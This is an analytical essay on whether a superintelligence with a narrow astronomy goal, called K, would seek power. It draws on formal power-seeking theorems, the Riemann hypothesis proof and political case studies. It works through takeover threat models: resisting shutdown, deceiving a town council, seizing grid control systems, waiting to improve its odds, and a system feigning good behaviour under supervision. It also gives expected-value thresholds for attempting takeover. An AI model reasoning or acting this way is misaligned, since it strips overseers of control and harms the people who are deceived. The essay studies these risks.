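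Hirashima and colleagues report that their method is 113 times faster than the previous state of the art, but that figure measures elapsed time, not energy. They estimate that the older method would take 315 hours per million simulated years on about 2,000 processor cores, or 630,000 core-hours. Their method took 2.78 hours on 7.1 million cores, or about 20 million core-hours. The comparison is rough because the cores differ and 2,000 of them might not be able to hold such a large simulation. In the team's own code, the network allowed time steps ten times longer than the conventional method needed after a supernova, so a tenfold energy saving is a more plausible guess than a hundredfold one.

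K could use a learned substitute to study how supernovae affect a galaxy, but would learn nothing new about supernovae themselves, because the network reproduces the explosions in its training data.

Better chips could reduce the energy much further. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Frontier spent about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules on each arithmetic operation in Frontier-E. If one operation erases about 1,000 bits, which is a guess, chips at the Landauer limit would use about 20 million times less energy. The star-by-star simulation of Frontier-E's volume would then take around 15 hours of the world's electricity instead of 33,000 years.

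Nobody knows how to build such chips. But a superintelligence short of electricity might gain more from working on chip design than on power plants, and the limit is not absolute, because in principle a computer can avoid erasing most of its bits. Even so, a 20-million-fold energy saving would let K halve the smallest length its simulation resolves only about six times. If K's goal were open-ended, it would use the better chips to run larger simulations, and would then want more electricity again.

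### What more computing would not reveal

A small difference in a galaxy's starting conditions can grow until two simulations no longer agree. Suppose errors double every 100 million years, a figure chosen only for illustration, and K's starting error shrinks in proportion to the smallest length it resolves. Each halving of that length would then keep the forecast accurate for another 100 million years but require 16 times as much computation. Seventeen halvings would use roughly the Sun's energy output for a year and extend the forecast by 1.7 billion years. To extend it by ten billion years, K would need 100 halvings and about 10¹²⁰ times as much computation.

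Because of this, K could not work out the detailed history of one particular galaxy, but it could work out the typical history of many. Pillepich and colleagues mention the butterfly effect as a problem mainly for simulations of only a few galaxies. In a large sample the differences tend to average out, so K could still learn, for example, what fraction of galaxies become discs and why.

K also doesn't know the exact conditions the universe started from. Cosmological simulations begin with random ripples that have the right statistical properties, so the universe they produce is only statistically similar to ours. To reconstruct the Milky Way's past, K would have to work backwards from what telescopes can see now. Some of the evidence is gone, because once stars and gas have mixed thoroughly, many different pasts lead to almost the same present.

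For some questions, observations are already the bottleneck. The Frontier-E simulation contains about 570,000 clusters of galaxies, while astronomers have observed fewer than 50,000. The random error in a count of n objects is roughly 1/√n, which gives 0.13% for the simulation and at least 0.45% for the sky. The combined error is at least 0.47%. An infinitely large simulation would reduce this only to 0.45%, but observing ten times as many clusters would bring it below 0.2%.

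If two recipes for black holes both reproduce the observed masses and sizes of galaxies, running either on a bigger machine will not show which is right. K could run both to find where their predictions differ, such as in the temperature of the gas far outside a galaxy, but it would then have to measure that gas with a telescope. Once K knows which observation would decide between the recipes, that observation is worth more than another simulation.

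A finer simulation would remove some of the recipes, since a program that resolves a gas cloud can calculate how it collapses. But the simulation would need new ones. The RIKEN run has a particle for every star and still relies on a separate model to predict when a star will explode. K would have to simulate the inside of the star to calculate that from first principles.

So K's demand for chips might level off while it waited for data. But K might be no easier to satisfy, because telescopes need glass, rockets, land and dark skies, which it would also have to get from other people. Its demand for resources would end only if it had a question that some feasible combination of computing and observation could settle, and if it then accepted the answer.

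### The Riemann hypothesis

Minsky's example of a machine that consumes the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis involves a question of that kind. The hypothesis is about where a certain mathematical function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is either true or false, and one valid proof settles it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The AI might not stop after finding a proof. Like Bostrom's agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it could always gain a little by checking again.

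Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that its proof contains an error, and that each independent check misses an error one time in ten. After six checks, the chance of an undetected error is one in a hundred million, and a seventh would still reduce it. If the AI cares about nothing else and gives up nothing by using its machines, it will run the seventh check, then build more machines to run others. But if each check uses resources worth a millionth as much to the AI as a correct answer, it will stop after four.

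On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He wrote it in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, connects the result to Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the hypothesis. There are no reports of Claude seizing any resources.

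Claude had already tried the problem that summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a member of staff asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It still had no proof, but it got a substantial result on a related question, wrote it up, and suggested that a human expert check it. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens (pieces of words). Unlike Bostrom's AI, which nobody can get to stop, Claude had initial doubts, and the staff member's main contribution was to send messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped it get past them.

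In November, Alpöge played a larger part in the mathematics. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he steered the work towards a promising simplified case and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also decided what to do with the result. *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that he messaged Anthropic's chief executive to ask about announcing it, because the company was about to go public.

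The checking took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof on 21 November. Dozens of people had compiled it, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. In case Lean's own logic was faulty, the communities also used two checkers that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result. That proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. An AI like Bostrom's could go on to doubt set theory as well, but the mathematicians stopped there and declared "full confidence".

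Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original 17 million. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version passed every check the next day. An AI that had built enough machines to handle the original would have built far more than it needed.

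These events count against the old story's assumption that a problem this hard would take a planet's worth of computing. Nobody could have known in advance how much it would take, and the amount turned out to depend on finding the right ideas. An even more capable system might have needed less. K could be similarly wrong about how much computing its questions about galaxies require.

They are much weaker evidence about how K would behave. Claude was working on a request from people who could end the session, and nothing suggests that proving the hypothesis was its only goal. It was also not a superintelligence, and we can learn little from a system that couldn't take over a power grid about whether a more capable one would. Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning that the same methods could "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams accepts that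 this is possible, but also that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

No program can certify that a model of galaxies is correct and complete in the way that Lean can certify a proof. K's model could match every galaxy in one survey to within 1% and still show a mismatch in the next survey, or at 0.1%. K would have real errors left to correct, whereas Bostrom's AI has to doubt a finished proof to find a reason to continue.

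## Whether power is useful for almost any goal

Premise 3 is that control over resources and institutions is an effective way for K to get compute and energy. It is a special case of Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that power helps an agent reach almost any goal. If the general claim holds, we can predict that K will want power without knowing anything about galaxies.

An old objection is that the argument that power is useful for almost any goal projects human ambition onto machines. Carlsmith replies that the argument doesn't rely on facts about humans. Because power is useful, a machine with a goal would have a reason to seek it even though it didn't evolve to be ambitious. He takes more seriously the objection that people who try to train a system not to seek power might find it fairly easy, since nobody was trying to prevent power-seeking when humans evolved.

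Several researchers have tried to prove the general claim mathematically, without any assumptions about human psychology. For that they needed a definition of power.

### Power as average value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R assigns each state a reward, which the agent collects each time it visits that state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can expect to collect starting from state s.

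That value depends on the agent's goal. To get a measure of power that does not, Turner and colleagues average it over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which its choices can't affect. The factor in front converts the total reward, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into something like an average per step.

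Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a dead end stays there forever and collects that state's reward, which averages ½, so the dead end has a POWER of ½. An agent at a junction leading to three dead ends can pick the one with the highest reward, which averages ¾, so the junction has a POWER of ¾. With k dead ends to choose from, the junction's POWER is k/(k + 1). The second dead end adds about 0.17 and the hundredth only about 0.0001, so by this measure an agent with many options gains little from another.

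The agent can now go left to a single dead end or right to the junction with three. Each of the four dead ends is equally likely to be the best, so a very patient agent goes right three times in four. A less patient agent goes right less often because the junction delays reaching a dead end by a step. With these rewards, the chance that going right is optimal is ½ + γ/4, which is 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 0, when the agent cares only about the next step.

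### What the theorem proves

The result does not require the rewards to be independent. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four dead ends in 24 ways. The highest number lies past the junction in 18 of them and to the left in six. Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among all the states, including the start and the junction, which leaves the ratio in this example at three to one. They call the full set of shuffled versions a reward function's orbit. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many members of every orbit favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. This is what they mean when they write that "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power.

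The main condition is a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. After some pairs of states are swapped, everything the agent could have done on the left must be among the things it can do on the right. One version of the theorem holds for any discount rate, but it requires the copy to match step by step. The fork doesn't meet this requirement because the route to the right is a step longer. Another version covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It depends on where the agent can end up, not on how long it takes to get there, so the fork meets its condition.

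Turner and colleagues apply the second version to shutdown, which models often represent as a dead end. If Pac-Man runs into a ghost, the game freezes on one final screen, but while he stays alive he can still reach thousands of other situations. So an agent that maximises average reward avoids the ghost under most ways of rewarding these situations, even though most of those rewards are nothing like the game's own score.

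The theorem covers only perfect decision-makers in finite worlds that they can fully observe. The version for average reward shows where agents tend to end up, but not what they do on the way. In some environments, gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so a few goals with a great deal to gain can raise it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents gather resources at other people's expense.

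### Imperfect agents and learned goals

No real system is a perfect decision-maker. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces perfection with a weaker property, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can change the outcome it picks. In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. If an agent's settings make it choose death, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and a similar swap makes it choose the apple. So for every setting that leads to death, at least two lead to survival. In general, if n different swaps turn the agent away from an outcome, and no two of them produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings avoid that outcome as lead to it.

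Retargetability is easy to satisfy. An agent that picks an outcome at random counts as retargetable, since it survives two times in three whatever its settings, but an agent that always picks death does not. The result is therefore very general, but an agent can "tend to seek power" in this sense without wanting anything. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because the results of a method that can teach a system many different tasks depend heavily on the reward.

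Trained systems, however, do not get their goals from a random shuffle. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that fit everything a system did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

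Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on. The states it can reach from there never came up in training, so a goal that fits the training perfectly still does if their rewards are shuffled. In this model, shutdown gives its reward once, while a state the agent can revisit gives its reward repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a revisitable state therefore produces a goal that favours carrying on. With n revisitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown, so with three such states, at least three quarters do.

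The result depends on several stated assumptions. The system must learn a goal, and that goal must be a random pick from all those that fit its training. The agent must be patient, and it must be unable to reach anything it encountered in training. Rewards can never be negative, because an agent that expected only bad experiences from carrying on would prefer to stop.

The assumption that the goal is picked at random is the hardest of these to defend, since training presumably favours some goals over others. It might favour good goals, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason it might favour bad ones. A system with undesirable goals that expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour would behave well and earn high reward, which would reinforce those goals.

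### A model with resources in it

Avoiding shutdown is very different from acquiring power plants. An earlier model, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's actions in each region use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total.

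"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it gives back every resource it uses and produces something extra. For example, solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, a cheap lunch is available there, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

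They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent's goal is to have as many bits as possible set to 1 in its own region. It can burn any bit in any region to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to flip a bit. Suppose it starts with four 0s in its region and no energy, and a neighbouring region also has four bits. If it uses only its own bits, it has to burn two to flip the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns the neighbour's four bits instead, it ends with four. Its goal doesn't concern the neighbour's region, so it would burn those bits whatever pattern they formed.

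An agent may take resources from a valley even if it cares a little about what happens there. Suppose the valley's electricity would raise the agent's total by 10 units, and the difference between the valley's best and worst fates is worth 3 units to the agent. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the valley. If that difference is worth 12 units, the theorem no longer applies, but the valley may still not be safe. In the bit universe, an agent that cares about a region fills it with 1s and burns most of what is left, so anyone who wanted the region kept as it was is no better off.

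Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful agent would probably find the Earth's surface worth the trouble of using. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. At that rate, about one square kilometre of solar panels with 20% efficiency could run a supercomputer like Frontier.

The model leaves out most of what makes taking resources difficult. The agent knows the result of every action in advance, and extra resources can never hurt it. Other people are only part of the agent's environment, and it trades with them only when that serves its goal better than the alternatives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model cannot show when an agent with limited foresight would start behaving this way. Tarsney adds that results based on such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

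### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what one could predict about a superintelligence, Sia, if her desires were random. He assigns a random desirability to every way the world could go. No outcome is more likely than another to appeal to Sia, and knowing how much she likes one doesn't help predict how much she likes the others.

On these assumptions, if Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even when one act seems more useful, such as building a power station rather than leaving the land alone. Sia's desires concern entire histories of the world, including her own part in them, and a random desire is as likely to favour the histories in which she leaves the land alone as those in which she builds.

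Gallow does find some biases when there are more than two options or a series of choices. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. She may find a certain result wonderful or terrible, but the value of an act with many possible results is an average, which tends to be middling and so is seldom the highest. The effect can be modest. In his example with three acts, her chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

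Sia also tends to keep her present desires, at least in simple cases, because changing them would lead her to choose things later that she now likes less. And she tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take the one prize available today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. Nine times in ten, the prize she likes best is one of tomorrow's, so she waits. This agrees with Turner and colleagues, since waiting gives her more options.

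Gallow disagrees with them about what this bias means. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, the bias favours roulette because it can lead to further choices. So an agent can lean towards more choices without leaning towards survival, and Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. The first bias might even count against Sia improving her own mind, since she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose. He also points out that a bias can make a choice more likely without making it likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

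In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) object that Gallow's negative results also depend on random desires. They argue that the relevant goals are the ones future systems will actually have, which will reflect human intentions and training. Gallow could fairly answer that he took the assumption from his opponents, who wanted to predict a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its goals. But people build machines to produce results, such as a cure or an accurate model, and few would build one that cared equally about every detail of how it got there. A power station is more likely to help than hinder an agent that cares about results.

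### Comparing options by power

Tarsney offers the most careful defence of the general claim, though only a partial one. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. The larger this set is, the more power the agent has. He then asks what an agent with randomly drawn preferences would do. The distribution they are drawn from favours no outcome and rules out no pattern of preferences except indifference to everything.

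"Larger" can mean several things, and the strength of the prediction depends on which one applies.

| How position A compares with position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Is more likely to choose A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and extends beyond them in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A would offer all of B's lotteries and more if one relabelled the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A |
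| After relabelling, A would extend beyond B in every direction | Is more likely to choose A |

The first two results come close to being true by definition. Gallow had already objected that if power just means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney responds that his results also show agents accepting risks to gain power. An agent would not take risks for candles it had no use for. Suppose K's prospects are worth 0.6 in its present position and would be worth 0.9 with a second data centre. If K asks for one, there is a probability p that the operators shut it down, an outcome worth 0. Asking is the better choice for K if 0.9(1 − p) is more than 0.6, which means p must be below one in three.

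A harder problem is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of ½, leaving ⅙ for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers the first position, because it is then certain of a good result instead of getting one five times in six. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of ½ instead of ⅓. Whichever position we call more powerful, one of these agents will choose the other. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

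The difficulty shrinks when power is close to absolute, so Tarsney expects the general claim to predict best there. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever it wanted, and almost absolute power would be almost as good. An agent within reach of such power would be tempted unless it already expected to do very well without it or the attempt had serious drawbacks.

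One person's power, in Tarsney's sense, also need not reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each give way to anyone with a different suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way, as with K and a council that opposes its power lines.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad argued in June 2026 that no leading defence of the general claim shows that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

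An informal defence begins with the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Thorstad agrees that this is difficult but asks how large the errors would be. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goals but do no harm. The well-known experimental failures, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests, mostly involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

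That conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do. It shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* predicts that a badly motivated system will behave well for as long as it expects a penalty for doing otherwise. Thorstad is right, though, that a small error in a system's goals does not by itself imply a disastrous one.

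He has three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which he takes as representative of the formal work. The first is that resisting shutdown is different from trying to take over. An agent with more POWER is better able to reach its goals, which might include saving the whales. The objection seems correct, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from staying switched on to accumulating resources. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares does supply that step, but only for agents with perfect foresight.

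Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of rooms that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 96 rooms and there are four dead ends outside it. If the agent's reward for each is an independent random number, its favourite is in Dreamland 96% of the time, so designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem will want to reply that no sensible agent would care which room it counted sheep in. In that case there are only five options, and Dreamland is the best one 20% of the time. But then we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states in a model unless we know which differences between states matter to the agent.

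Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's values does not show which values the agent is likely to have. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two options produces someone who would rather rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one.

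Krakovna and Kramar's work answers part of this, because they shuffle only the rewards for situations that never came up in training, where the system's record is compatible with any rewards. Thorstad expects a capable learner to carry its values over into new situations, as most people do. Which of them is right depends on how trained systems generalise, which has to be tested by experiment. Tarsney rightly says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But a chance anywhere near 50% has to be argued for, and Thorstad objects that the usual arguments don't establish one that high.

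### Which kinds of power help K

These disputes are all about agents whose goals nobody knows. We know K's goal, so we can ask directly what K would do with a given kind of power. Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER allows for this because it can average over a single reward function as well as over millions. K's POWER in a given position then measures how much K can expect to learn about galaxies from there.

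This can reverse the prediction. Suppose that going left at the fork gives K an observatory, while going right gives it a choice between a vineyard, a football league and a perfume company. An agent with random goals goes right three times in four, but K always goes left. If the options on the right were a chip factory, a power station and a rocket launch site, K might well go right, but it would do so because of what the options were rather than how many there were.

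Chips, electricity and telescopes are obviously useful to K, and money is useful because it can buy any of them. For the same reason, K would accept the vineyard as a gift if the money from selling it were worth more to K than the time and attention the sale would take.

Staying switched on is useful too, but how useful depends on how the designers worded the goal. If the goal is for K itself to know how galaxies form, K can't achieve it after being shut down. If the goal is only for an accurate model to exist, K should step aside for a successor that would build a better one.

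Many other kinds of power would not help K. Its model would not become more accurate if K convinced every astronomer that the model was correct, decided what schools teach, or even moved galaxies, if it could. An army would help only if someone threatened K's machines or held something K needed, and keeping one would use up resources that could have gone into simulations.

The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares applies to an agent with a known goal, so it can be applied to K. K cares about the land around its data centre only insofar as what happens there affects astronomy. Solar panels on that land would eventually produce more energy than it took to make and install them, and while K is short of electricity, the surplus would improve its model. If K could build the panels without any further consequences, every optimal plan would therefore include building them or something similar. But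 if taking the land led the operators to shut K down, K would lose more than it gained, and the plan would no longer be a "cheap lunch" in the theorem's sense. Whether K would take the land depends on how people would respond, which the theorem's model assumes K already knows.

K's reasons for seeking power also depend on how demanding its goal is. If K has to reach a fixed accuracy and has nearly done so, it is like Tarsney's agent that is satisfied with most outcomes. It mainly needs power to protect itself against a few bad ones, such as losing its data or being switched off too early. If K's goal is open-ended, it is more like the agent that is hard to satisfy, and would accept a greater risk for a chance at far more compute.

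Premise 3 therefore depends only on the narrower fact that other people control things K would use, not on the general claim about power. An institution matters to K if it can grant or refuse chips, electricity, telescope time or permission to keep running.

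## How a need for energy becomes a need for political influence

Others can withhold chips and funding from K, as well as grid connections and building permits. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and governments can forbid them to sell to a particular buyer. If K's work depends on public money, a legislature sets its budget.

A buyer with enough money can still be refused. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk said that China would be making vast numbers of advanced chips if it could buy the necessary machines, but a ban kept it from buying them from ASML, a Dutch company. He still expected China to have compelling chips within three or four years. K could also try to build what it could not buy, but a chip factory needs land and electricity.

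K needs political influence only because it shares a planet with people who were there first. Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER, imagines a universe on his blog, TurnTrout, in which an AI lives in one half, people live in the other, and neither half can affect the other. The AI has no reason to seek power over those people, even if its designers got its goal badly wrong.

### A physics project that depended on Congress

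American physicists learned how much answering a research question can depend on politics when Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Waxahachie, Texas. They had proposed it in a book as a machine to reveal the origin of matter. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), small-town politicians and congressmen saw the same book as a promise of 15,000 local jobs.

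In 1991 the House of Representatives voted 251 to 165 against cancelling the Superconducting Super Collider. The American Physical Society's history *October 1993* reports that the estimated cost then rose to $11.5 billion, the new Congress wanted to cut spending, and the collider had to compete for money with the International Space Station. The House voted to end the project by 280 to 150 in June 1993 (AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider*, 1993) and by 282 to 143 in October (AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993). Congress had by then spent about $2 billion on it.

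Much of what changed between 1991 and 1993 was political. In *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, the historian Michael Riordan (2000) emphasizes the end of the Cold War, which shifted the priorities of American science policy and made cutting the deficit seem more urgent. An election had also changed the House. According to the American Institute of Physics, 81 of the 113 first-term members who took part in the key vote opposed the collider, and many had campaigned on cutting spending and knew little about the project. If those 81 had voted the other way, the collider would have survived either of the 1993 votes.

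A K in charge of the collider would have needed 70 members to change sides in October, so it would have had reason to court them much as it courted the council. It would also have had to answer the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most government spending and had objected in 1992 to paying for a small group's curiosity.

But the physics could have been done without winning more votes. Riordan thinks a smaller collider would have been much more achievable, and CERN, the European laboratory, eventually found the Higgs boson. If K could have foreseen the vote, it might have asked for less money or helped the Europeans.

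### The same problem in 2026

AI companies now need so much electricity that their situation resembles K's. Musk told Patel that power limited large computing sites on the ground, and guessed that by the end of 2026 companies would have more chips than they could switch on. Part of his answer is to move computing into orbit, off the grid. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and expects to start launching computing satellites as early as 2028. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed in June before selling shares to the public, describes a company mission that includes both understanding "the true nature of the universe" and harnessing the Sun to power a truth-seeking AI. Musk talked about launching at least 100 gigawatts of solar power a year. By comparison, the whole United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

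A company operating in orbit has no town council to deal with, but it still needs chips, rockets and permission to launch them, so it has to deal with other officials instead.

Long projects also give people a reason to keep control. In 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese version of an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk says he needs enough voting power to protect long and risky projects, such as Mars and AI, from investors who want quick returns. Each share in one class of SpaceX stock carries ten votes, and the company warns buyers in its filing that Musk will be able to decide matters that need shareholder approval. K would have the same reason to care who ran the company that owned its machines.

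Musk had less success with government. He told Isaacson that the presidential election and his political work had distracted him for a year. He gave free markets and less bureaucracy as his reasons for that work, not electricity. Even with access to the Oval Office, he concluded that government would not fix the deficit from within, because anyone who cuts spending makes many enemies. For premise 3 to hold in national politics, K would have to be considerably better at politics than one of the richest people in the world. A superintelligence might be, but a local utility looks easier to influence first.

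### Four routes to a grid connection

K could pay for its grid connection by designing and selling drugs or software. It could use true claims and sound arguments to persuade the people who decide whether to connect it. It could deceive them, perhaps by hiding how much electricity the site would eventually draw. Or it could seize the electricity by breaking into the grid's control systems or threatening the people who run them.

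A reasonable test of whether K has taken control is whether the people responsible can still refuse, and can change their minds later. If K seizes the resources, they immediately lose that ability. They also lose it if K deceives the council, because the council still votes, but not on the project K means to build.

When K earns money or persuades people, they can refuse it at first, but that may not last. Suppose K buys the utility, or pays so much of the town's taxes that no council could afford to lose it. Nobody can turn K down any more, even though every transaction was lawful and every seller was willing. Persuasion is harder to judge when the persuader is a superintelligence. If K picks each argument for its effect on a particular council member, the council may be unable to refuse even though everything K tells it is true.

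Persuasion can also be hard to distinguish from deception. Four years after Congress cancelled the collider, a Department of Energy report found that the initial estimates had left out about $500 million for detectors, $400 million for early operations, $118 million for management and $60 million for land. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* adds that the project never fully set up a system for tracking costs, which hid large overruns. No one has to lie to produce such an optimistic budget, but it still meant that Congress was judging the project on an estimate that was over $1 billion too low.

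### When a takeover pays

K's choice between these routes depends on what each would bring and how likely it is to work. Suppose that earning and persuading would bring K 10,000 units of resources for certain. A takeover would bring 1,000,000 units with probability p, but if it failed, K would be left with 1. Write v(R) for the value to K of what it could learn with R units. The takeover is the better choice when

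p × v(1,000,000) + (1 − p) × v(1) > v(10,000),

which means that p must be greater than

[v(10,000) − v(1)] / [v(1,000,000) − v(1)].

If value is proportional to resources, K would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 9,999/999,999, or about 1%. It would attempt one that it expected to fail 98 times in 100, because success would bring a hundred times the resources it could get lawfully.

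If knowledge grows with the logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of knowledge. Starting from 1 unit, K would get four such increases by the lawful route and six from a successful takeover. An attempted takeover would therefore risk four increases to gain two more. It would yield more knowledge on average only if 6p is more than 4, where p is the probability of success, so p must be above 67%.

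Which of these describes K depends on what its designers told it to count.

| What K values | How value depends on resources R | Takeover pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The number of galaxies simulated at a fixed level of detail | Proportional to R | 1% |
| The number of times it can halve the smallest detail | Proportional to log R | 67% |
| A small random error in a count of galaxies | Equal to −1/√R | 99.1% |

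The middle row follows from the energy needed for finer simulations, since each halving takes about sixteen times as much as the last. In the bottom row, K already has nearly all the precision it could want, so it could gain very little and lose a great deal.

Diminishing returns restrain K because they make the resources it is sure of worth more than the ones it might add. The strength of this restraint depends on how much K would lose if a takeover failed. In the logarithmic case, if failure left K with 100 units instead of 1, the chance of success it would need would fall from 67% to 50%. If failure still left K with 1 unit, but more generous operators let it get 100,000 units lawfully, it would need an 83% chance.

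But a K that is 99.9% sure of success will attempt the takeover in all three cases. As long as a million units are worth even slightly more to K than ten thousand, some probability of success below 100% is high enough to justify the attempt. Diminishing returns therefore restrain a system that doubts it would win, but a superintelligence may have very little doubt. Tarsney reached a similar conclusion about agents close to absolute power.

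If K had a 30% chance of a successful takeover today, it could also wait. It could spend ten years lawfully building data centres and making itself useful to officials, and so raise its chance to 90%. K would decide when to act using its own estimate of its chances, so if it were overconfident, it might attempt a takeover and fail.

### What else has to be true

The calculation leaves out any dislike K might have of lying or stealing. Carlsmith includes it in a later essay on when an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in problematic and unintended ways. He thinks people too often move from "power would be useful" to "the AI will seek it", and admits that his own earlier work was vague about this step.

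His first requirements are that the AI acts by making plans, sticks to them, and includes rogue plans among those it considers. It also has to care about results far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have no time to break into extra computers, however much they would help. K easily meets these requirements because it is a skilled planner and its goal has no deadline, so it can wait years for a power station.

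Going rogue must also look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it and would have to live under a false name afterwards. She might decline because she likes her job, because the money would be little use to her on the run, because stealing is wrong, or because she is afraid of getting caught.

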